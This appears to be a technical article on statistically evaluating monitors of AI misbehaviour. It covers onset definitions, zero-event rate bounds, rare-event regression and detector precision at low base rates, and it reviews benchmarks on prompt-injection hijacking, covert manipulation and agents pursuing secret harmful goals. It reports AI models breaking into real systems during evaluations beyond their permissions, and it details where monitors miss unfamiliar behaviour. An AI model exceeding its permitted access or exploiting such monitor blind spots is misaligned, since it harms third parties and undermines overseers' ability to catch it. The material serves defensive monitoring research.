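One reasonable rule is to call an act an escalation if it differs from earlier ones only in how much harm it does, and an onset if it adds a new element. An agent that deletes ten files against instructions and later deletes a thousand has escalated. If it then hides the deletion, that is an onset of concealment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and treat misaligned or covert behaviour alone as a possible precursor. The break-ins would count as escalations, since Anthropic found no attempt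 to conceal them.

### Which cases are at risk

A deployment that is already in an episode of misbehaviour cannot have an onset of the same behaviour. Analysts often code such periods as zero, meaning "no onset", and *Estimating Onsets of Binary Events in Panel Data* (Beiser-McGrath, 2015) shows why this biases the results. In civil war data, for example, a zero can then mean either peace or continuing conflict, and a statistical model cannot distinguish them. A factor may also affect the start of a conflict differently from its duration. When Beiser-McGrath reanalysed the causes of civil war, the handling of these periods considerably changed the size of the estimated effects and which causes looked robust.

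Suppose a perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 bad weeks in the earlier example of 1,000 deployment-weeks, which had 10 onsets and 90 recurrences. If an analyst codes the recurrences as zeros, 90 of the alerts count as false alarms and the monitor's precision on onsets is 10%. The analyst should instead remove the 90 recurrence weeks, along with the one week after each of the ten spells, when the clean period is not yet complete. In the remaining 900 weeks at risk, the monitor raises ten alerts, all correct.

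The removal applies only to the behaviour that is occurring. While an agent is inventing figures in billing, billing is still at risk of a first password misuse.

### Merging linked runs

Runs that share a prompt, a target or a cause are not independent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 as a single incident. All four came from the same evaluation and attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. Including the incident that Anthropic found later, there were seven runs across four incidents. A monitor that caught only the Opus 4.7 runs would have a recall of 57% by run but 25% by incident.

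How far to merge incidents is a matter of judgement. All four happened in evaluations from one outside partner, with internet access left open by mistake, so someone who merged by cause might count only one. Merging by cause would be right for estimating how often such accidents happen, but it seems too strict for scoring a monitor, because the models did quite different things once online. The simplest solution is to keep every run in the data with a label for its group, count each group once in the headline recall, and calculate uncertainty by resampling groups instead of runs.

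### Scoring onsets separately

Suppose an ordinary monitor covers the same 1,000 deployment-weeks and catches 85 of the 100 bad weeks. The table compares it with the original persistence baseline, which flags each week that follows a bad week.

| | Onsets (10) | Recurrences (90) | All bad weeks (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2 (20%) | 83 (92%) | 85 (85%) |
| Persistence baseline | 0 (0%) | 90 (100%) | 90 (90%) |
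| Alert from either | 2 (20%) | 90 (100%) | 92 (92%) |

The detector caught only 20% of onsets, which is not apparent from its overall recall of 85%. That overall recall is also lower than the baseline's. For a team that already follows up known cases, the detector adds two onsets (last row). Ten onsets are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from about 3% to 56%.

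Precision should also be calculated separately for weeks at risk. If the monitor also raises 15 false alarms, all in weeks at risk, its overall precision is 85%. But only two of the 17 alerts in weeks at risk are real, so precision in those weeks is 12%. An alert in the second week of a spell counts as a recurrence caught, and the team should record the one-week delay separately to distinguish a slightly late alert from no alert.

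### Splitting the data

A detector needs testing on data that wasn't used to build it. A random split of transcripts doesn't ensure this, because it can put event 1 in the training data and event 2, from the same run, in the test data. All the events in an episode, and all the runs in a linked group, belong on the same side of the split.

A split by time, like the one Mueller and Rauh used, needs a gap between periods if the label depends on later events. Zakotianskyi predicts whether a conflict will begin within 12 months, so the label for one January depends on events up to the next. The thesis leaves an 11-month buffer between the validation data, which help to tune the model, and the test data. Without the buffer, the model would learn from events in the test period. A monitor that predicts misbehaviour in the next four weeks also needs a gap, unlike one that assesses only the current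 act.

Each event also needs two dates, one for when it happened and one for when it was discovered. Anthropic's January incident was discovered only in August, after three incidents that happened in April or later. The date of the act should determine which incident was first. What the detector may use as input should depend on the date of discovery, since a detector running in May could not have used the January incident.

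Splitting the data by model version, with version 1 for training and version 2 for testing, shows whether the detector still works after an update. Splitting by kind of behaviour, with a whole kind of misbehaviour left out of training, shows whether it can detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, on which monitors can lose most of their recall.

Applying all three splits to the invented log leaves very little to test on. With deployments as the unit and the whole log as the clean period, a split at week 10 puts events 7 to 10 in the test data, but only events 8 and 9 are onsets. If the team also holds out password misuse, it must drop events 5 and 6 from training, and event 9 is the only onset left to test on. The team must also label onsets before splitting the log, because someone who labelled only the test data would not see the earlier events in billing and support, and would count events 7 and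 10 as onsets as well.

### Signs of a bad definition

Several errors show up in the results even if nobody noticed them during labelling:

- The detector's onset score collapses when someone removes prior incidents from its inputs. For true onsets the removal should cost little. A modest drop can be legitimate if the inputs included milder acts or incidents in other deployments.
- The persistence baseline catches some onsets, which means that the clean period is shorter than the baseline's memory and relapses have got into the data.
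- The number of onsets changes sharply when the clean period moves from four weeks to three.
- Most of a monitor's false alarms fall inside known episodes. The analyst has probably coded continuing misbehaviour as harmless.
- A few prompts or targets supply most of the onsets.
- Onsets bunch together just after logging begins, after the date of a split or after an upgrade to the monitor. They may be old behaviours that people had only just become able to see.
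- Two people label the same 50 transcripts and disagree about which acts are new. If they can't settle it by rereading the definition, the definition needs rewriting before anyone scores a detector against it.

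## Estimating a rate from few or no occurrences

A strict definition of an onset leaves a team with few cases to count, and often none. The team still needs an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, because a detector's precision depends on that rate.

### No occurrence in n runs

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, we look for the p at which such a record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

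(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications in more than 30 patients.

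After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%. A deployment of a million runs could therefore still contain 300 occurrences, though the true number may be zero.

A team can also use the rule to work out how many runs it needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with rate p at least once, it needs about 3/p runs, or 30,000 if the behaviour happens once in 10,000 runs. The table gives the chance that a test finds nothing at several true rates, with figures from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

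| True rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first two sizes are those of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and of the largest test set that Kaur reviewed. Kaur defends such tests for common failures. If a model shows no failures on 520 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about fourteenfold, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. Most onsets that matter probably involve failure rates of 0.1% or less.

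### When n is smaller than it looks

The derivation assumes that the detector catches every occurrence. If the detector has recall r, a run contains a detected occurrence with probability rp, and the bound becomes 3/(rn). With a recall of 50%, 10,000 runs without a detected occurrence are consistent with a rate of up to 600 occurrences per million runs.

A zero count gives no information about r. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a few, but human reviewers judged all the flagged samples they checked to be false positives. Souly and colleagues write that the lack of confirmed cases made the grader hard to tune. For the same reason, nobody could measure its recall on real sabotage by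 these models.

A search can also miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the evaluation transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. This reduces n instead of r, but it raises the bound in the same way.

Linked runs reduce n as well. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test that ran each prompt three times on each model. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, all three runs were safe, and a small group of prompts caused most of the failures, with several failing every time. A second run of the same prompt therefore adds less information than a run of a new one. The usual adjustment is

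effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per prompt, or per family of similar prompts. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs within a family are no more alike than other runs, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. The table applies both adjustments to 10,000 clean runs.

| Situation | Effective n | Occurrences per million that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect detector | 10,000 | 300 |
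| Recall of 50% | 5,000 | 600 |
| 25 runs per prompt, ρ = 0.1 | 2,941 | 1,020 |
| Both | 1,471 | 2,040 |

Kaur warns that using an effective n in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level suggests. The same happens when a team combines an upper bound on the rate with a lower bound on recall.

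Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, whereas Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful, because it may have been rounded.

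Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, needs particular care. According to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run only one trial.

None of these adjustments helps if the tested runs differ from the runs in actual use. A behaviour might appear only in situations that are very rare in the test but common in use. A test that finds no occurrences then places no limit on the behaviour's rate in use. Souly and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a model might sabotage research only where it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

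### A few occurrences

One occurrence in n independent runs raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Two raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. These multipliers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or one in 47,000. With so few incidents, the two-sided 95% interval is wide, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

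The choice of denominator makes a much larger difference. A reader who divides the two numbers in the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) gets one incident in 120 million transcripts. That rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first estimate, presumably because most of those transcripts came from runs where nothing similar could have happened. The best denominator for predicting whether such an incident will happen again under the same conditions would be the number of runs with open internet access from the one partner whose evaluations produced all four incidents. The resulting rate would probably be higher than either estimate.

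### Priors for events never seen

A team that has to compare costs needs a single expected rate or a distribution over possible rates, not just an upper bound. If it has observed no occurrences, it can get either only by adding an assumption. In Bayesian statistics, this assumption is the prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before seeing the data.

The usual prior for a probability is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* occurrences in *a* + *b* runs. After *n* further runs without an occurrence, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

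Several priors are meant to express ignorance about the rate. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, its 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which follows from the result in *The Bayesian Way* (2025) and is nearly identical to the bound from the rule of three. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the uniform prior as a common choice in safety engineering. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) also classes it as non-informative.

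A team may also have evidence on which to base a prior. Suppose an earlier version of the model misbehaved twice in 100,000 runs. Because the new version may behave differently, the team gives this record the weight of only 10,000 runs, which makes the prior Beta(0.2, 9,999.8). The table shows what each prior implies after 10,000 clean runs of the new version.

| Prior | Expected rate per million | 95% upper bound per million | Chance of at least one occurrence in the next million runs |
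|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 300 | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 50 | 192 | 90% |
| Earlier version | 10 | about 50 | 54% |

Every row uses the same data, but the expected rate varies tenfold, and the probability of a first occurrence ranges from nearly certain to only slightly above one half. With a hundred occurrences, the two "ignorant" priors would give almost the same answer.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude from such differences that the standard priors are not really non-informative when the count is zero. They also consider these priors unrealistic, since both put half their weight on rates above 50%. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A prior centred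 on that known risk lowers the bound to 0.11%.

This argument is convincing for a drug that resembles an earlier drug. For a new kind of AI misbehaviour, there may be no earlier record, and a prior based on an earlier model that behaved well assumes that the update changed little, which is often what the team is unsure about. The team should report results under several priors. If its decision depends on the choice of prior, it needs more runs.

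Choosing the highest plausible rate is not always cautious either, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate makes a positive result look less credible than it is. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it was just under 2% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the expected rate under their own prior, one in 14,000.

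A monitor that raises its first alert after thousands of quiet runs presents the same problem. Someone who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the alert. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also treats underestimates and overestimates separately, because an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate wastes auditing effort.

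### Training on more positives than there are in the world

Once a team has some positive cases, it can estimate the risk of each run separately. A standard method is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a run by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant called the intercept. The total is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the method then converts into p, the probability of misbehaviour in that run.

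King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, adapted the method for research on war. Their data had 303,814 observations, each covering a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. In most of the peaceful pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, the countries had little to do with each other.

Negatives add little information. An observation with estimated probability π contributes to the precision of the coefficients in proportion to π(1 − π). If the model has any predictive power, positives tend to have higher estimated probabilities than negatives. A case at 10% contributes about 90 times as much as a case at 0.1%. King and Zeng therefore recommend keeping every positive and drawing a random sample of negatives, seldom more than two to five for each positive. A researcher can start with equal numbers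 and add negatives until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. Goldstone and colleagues similarly matched three stable countries to each onset of instability. An AI team with 200 confirmed cases would need people to read 400 to 1,000 harmless transcripts instead of a million.

The sampling must not introduce other differences between the two groups. King and Zeng describe a study that samples liver cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population. Such a study would partly measure who goes to hospital. Likewise, if all the positives come from hacking evaluations and all the negatives from office work, a classifier can score well by recognising hacking evaluations.

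### Correcting the probability

A model trained on such a sample gives probabilities that are far too high, because positives are much rarer in use. Let τ be the true share of positives and ȳ their share in the sample. The sampling has multiplied the odds of every case by the same factor, so one subtraction from the intercept removes it:

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

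Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad runs gives a new run a score of 0.9, and one run in 1,000 is actually bad. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Subtracting ln(999 × 1), or 6.91, gives corrected log-odds of −4.71, a probability of about 0.9%. Dividing the odds directly is quicker and gives corrected odds of 9/999, or about 0.009. The table gives results for other scores and rates.

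| Score on balanced data | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

King and Zeng show that the same subtraction works for a neural network with a logistic output, so it applies to many trained classifiers. It does not apply to a language model prompted for a suspicion score between 0 and 1, unless someone has first checked, on a sample of known composition, that the scores behave like probabilities.

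The alternative is to weight the cases during training. Each positive gets the weight τ/ȳ and each negative (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the example these are 0.002 and 1.998, so one negative counts as much as 999 positives. Weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently, but it performs better in large samples when the model has the wrong form, for instance because it omits an interaction between two features. King and Zeng prefer the intercept correction when the researcher trusts the model's form, and weighting otherwise. Ordinary software gives badly wrong standard errors with weighting, so the researcher needs a robust formula.

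### Too few positives

Ordinary logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even when all the negatives are kept. If five bad runs and thousands of good ones are scored for suspiciousness, there are enough good runs to estimate the range of their scores well. But the five bad runs almost certainly do not include the least suspicious bad run that could occur, so the model places the boundary between the groups too high and gives borderline runs too low a probability of being bad.

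In a simplified case, King and Zeng find that the bias in the intercept is about (π̄ − 0.5)/[nπ̄(1 − π̄)], where n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of an event. For rare events this is close to −1/(2k), where k is the number of positives. With ten positives the estimated odds are about 5% too low, and with three about 15% too low, whether there are a thousand harmless transcripts or a million.

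They correct the estimates in two steps. First, they estimate the bias in all the coefficients and subtract it, which also reduces the variance. Then they raise small probabilities to allow for the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients, by adding (0.5 − π)π(1 − π) times the variance of the estimated log-odds, where π is the estimated probability. An estimate of 0.10% whose log-odds have a standard error of 1 becomes 0.15%.

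The statistician David Firth had published another solution in 1993. His method adds a penalty to the fitting procedure that is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior on the coefficients. King and Zeng found that its answers were almost always within half a percent of those from their own bias correction. Firth's method has the advantage that it works when a feature separates the two groups perfectly.

Perfect separation is common with a handful of onsets. Suppose an agent misbehaved in three of 1,000 runs with web access and in none of 9,000 runs without it. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for the web access coefficient. With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a case to each of the four cells of the table. The estimated rate is then 3.5/1,001, or 0.35%, with access and 0.5/9,001, or 56 in a million, without it. The Jeffreys prior gives the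 same estimate for 9,000 clean runs.

The added half-cases raise the implied number of occurrences in the 10,000 runs to about four, although there were only three. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) offer two ways to remove this excess. One re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. The other adds a variable that distinguishes real cases from artificial ones.

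In Puhr and colleagues' 45 simulated scenarios, both versions predicted better than Firth's original method. King and Zeng's method of raising small probabilities did worst in almost all of them, although it had done best in their own simulations. Puhr and colleagues think the result depends strongly on the setting. The 45 scenarios had event rates of 1% to 10% and more than 20 expected events, so they offer limited guidance for a team with three onsets.

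In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison suggests that a case could be made for always using Firth's method, since it takes almost no extra computing time. If a team needs probabilities as well as coefficients, one of its corrected versions seems a better default.

### What the corrections leave unchanged

Correcting the intercept moves every score in the same direction and keeps their order, so the AUC stays the same. The probabilities become more realistic, but a detector that ranked onsets below harmless runs will still do so.

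The true rate τ must also come from outside the training sample, for example from a random sample of runs that people have checked. If they checked 10,000 runs and found no misbehaviour, τ could be anything up to 0.03%, and the corrected probability for a score of 0.9 could be anything up to 0.27%. In a separate paper, King and Zeng give a range of estimates instead of one when τ is only partly known.

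The correction changes how common positives are, but it assumes that future positives will resemble the sampled ones. That assumption is reasonable for recurrences, but it is the one most likely to fail for onsets. Yang and colleagues found that a monitor can lose most of its recall on a new kind of behaviour. A corrected probability of 0.9% for a run therefore means a 0.9% chance of misbehaviour like that in the training data. The classifier's score may provide no information about the chance of a new kind of misbehaviour.

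## Testing a detector at realistic rarity and on unfamiliar behaviour

Most published tests of detectors are easier than real monitoring because misbehaviour makes up a large share of the test cases and is of a kind that the detector's builders already knew about. A first occurrence is rare and may be unfamiliar, so a detector needs to be tested under both conditions before anyone can rely on it to catch one.

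### Deriving precision

Precision is the probability of misbehaviour given an alert, and recall is the probability of an alert given misbehaviour. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(misbehaviour | alert) = P(alert | misbehaviour) × P(misbehaviour) / P(alert)

Every alert comes from either a bad run or a harmless one. Bad runs contribute recall × base rate, and harmless runs contribute false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). With the sum of the two as P(alert), Bayes' rule becomes the formula for precision. The ratio of the two is often easier to work with:

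true alerts / false alerts = (recall / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

Suppose one run in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. An alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 80, but those odds start at only 1 to 9,999. In a million runs, the detector raises 80 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.8%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1%.

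For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate must be 0.8/9,999, or about 0.008%, which is about one false alarm in 12,500 harmless runs.

In this example, the absence of an alert also raises the probability that a run is harmless only slightly, from 99.99% to 99.998%.

### Base-rate neglect

People often judge an alert by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) first applied the idea to computer security alarms. It uses the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

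Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about 100 false alarms a day, so at best 2% of its alarms are real.

A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day. About two-thirds of the alarms are then real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. That drop in recall lowers precision by eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate eliminates nearly all the precision.

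Axelsson acknowledges that the intrusion figures were assumptions. A longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compares the required false-positive rate with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. The paper also cites research on power station and paper mill operators suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

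Even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 transcripts would be too high for some AI monitoring. In the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, that rate would produce about 4,800 false alarms, while the four known incidents involved seven runs.

### One detector, two precisions

A single precision figure for all cases can hide poor performance on onsets, even when the detector is equally sensitive everywhere. Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate monitors 10,000 deployment-weeks. Half of them closely follow an earlier episode and have a base rate of 40%, and the other half follow a long clean period and have a base rate of 0.2%. These base rates are roughly the monthly risks that Mueller and Rauh found for countries just after a conflict and after ten quiet years.

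| | Weeks with misbehaviour | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after an episode | 2,000 | 1,600 | 150 | 91% |
| After a long clean period | 10 | 8 | 250 | 3% |
| All weeks | 2,010 | 1,608 | 400 | 80% |

A buyer who saw only the last row would expect four in five alerts to be real, but for deployments with a clean record, only one in 32 is. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector recognises a new behaviour as readily as a repeated one.

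### Detectors of hijacked agents

One of the most thorough tests at realistic rates concerns hijacked agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions, for example to send money or data, in the emails, web pages and files it reads through its tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in the records of agents' runs. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were bad. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six had no test on a second benchmark or data source.

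Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated precision for a setting where 2% of sessions are hijacked.

The table also includes AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needs no training on either benchmark. It uses a published prompt to have a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the planted text. AlignmentCheck used its own decision rule instead of a fitted threshold.

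| Detector | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Word-frequency classifier on the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |

Despite its AUC of 0.879, the logistic regression would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

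The choice of harmless runs also had a large effect on precision. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 against ordinary runs only, 0.076 with the benchmark's mix (27% hard negatives), and 0.039 against hard negatives only. A vendor could therefore raise the reported precision by about half just by leaving the hard negatives out of the benchmark's mix.

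The word-frequency classifier appeared to solve the problem mostly because it had learned how the benchmark's creators generated the data. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones. Removing the digits barely changed the score because many other words gave similar clues.

### New tools and a new benchmark

To simulate a deployment with unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid some or all of the tool names at test time. When they hid every name, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while a simple model that had never used tool names stayed at 0.830. The change was gradual, and the rankings had already begun to reverse when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

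The thresholds also failed, and with all tool names hidden, the neural network flagged 74% of harmless runs instead of 4.5%. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training run had used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid in the test, and AUC on familiar tools did not fall. Hiding some names during training is a simple precaution for anyone who builds a detector of this sort.

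They also tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. None did better than chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task was learnable. AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930. This suggests that a broad question about an agent's actions can transfer better than patterns learned from one dataset. However, they tested transfer in only one direction, and Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there.

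A good ranking still did not produce usable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of harmless ones, so at a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of correct alerts was 32% on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift.

### From hijacking to unprompted misbehaviour

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, which appear in its transcript, whereas an agent that misbehaves unprompted has no such instructions. The particular clues and AUCs therefore do not carry over to unprompted misbehaviour, and the 2% attack rate does not estimate how often it occurs. The arithmetic of precision still applies. Hard negatives and unfamiliar tools very probably have similar effects, and a detector very probably still risks learning how the benchmark was made, since many misbehaviour benchmarks are also synthetic.

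AlignmentCheck tests whose goal an agent's action serves. This would suit an agent with a secret goal, because it would be pursuing something the user had not set. But a monitor that tests only this could miss break-ins like those in the 2026 incidents, when Claude models broke into real systems while trying to solve the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of any other goal. For unprompted misbehaviour, the monitor should also check whether the agent had permission to use the means it did.

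### Judges that do not know what to look for

Naming the behaviour in a monitor's instructions can make a test too easy. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how much this helps the monitor in *Unknown Unknowns*. They defined ten kinds of covert manipulation, including hidden advertising, false claims of expertise and emotional pressure. They then had two small language models respond to 4,000 prompts, half with a manipulation and half without, and asked larger models to judge the responses.

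In one condition, the judge received a description of the manipulation to look for. In another, it had to decide whether any manipulation was present, without a list of the possible kinds. The last column shows the formula applied to the results from the second condition.

| Judge | Missed, kind described | Missed, no description | False-positive rate, no description | Precision at a 1% base rate, no description |
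|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulations. Claude Opus 4 missed almost none, but only because it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless responses. All four models are well behind current ones, so these error rates may be out of date. Still, GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1, because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulations.

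Srivastav and colleagues also tried giving the judge all ten descriptions at once. The share that o3 missed fell from 52% to 33%, still well above the 22% it missed when told the exact kind. A long list of known misbehaviours in the monitor's prompt therefore seems worthwhile, but it cannot include a kind nobody has thought of.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Each response had a label for only one kind of manipulation, so a judge that flagged another kind could be marked wrong. The misses are harder to excuse because the manipulations were overt and each fitted in a single reply, which Srivastav and colleagues consider an easier test than real use.

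### Predicting the first act

A monitor that reads only completed acts cannot prevent the first act of misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can recognise preparation for misbehaviour while every step still looks acceptable. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which academics. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the agent to favour particular candidates. The benchmark contains 1,000 sequences, some ethical and some unethical, and cuts off each unethical one before its first openly unethical step.

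The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Half the sequences are unethical, so a monitor that flags every sequence scores 0.67, which is the baseline for comparison.

People scored 0.907, excluding annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, and a classifier that uses the activations of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model trained specifically to recognise unsafe content, scored between 0.18 and 0.26. They had learned to recognise overt harm, which these sequences don't contain. Longer reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' scores on average, often because they judged each step separately or treated anything that followed a formal procedure as safe.

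*PreAct-Bench* also estimates precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of user requests that are malicious. This figure stands in for the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models. No model listed had both a miss rate of 25% or less on the unethical sequences and a precision of 70% or more. Gemma 3 27B missed 14%, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%.

Even if all 1,000 sequences had been harmless, GPT-5.4's zero false alarms would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were heading for misbehaviour, its precision would be 19%. The sequences are also synthetic and only five to ten steps long, so performance on long real runs could be quite different.

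### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It might detect a lie even when the text looks convincing. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

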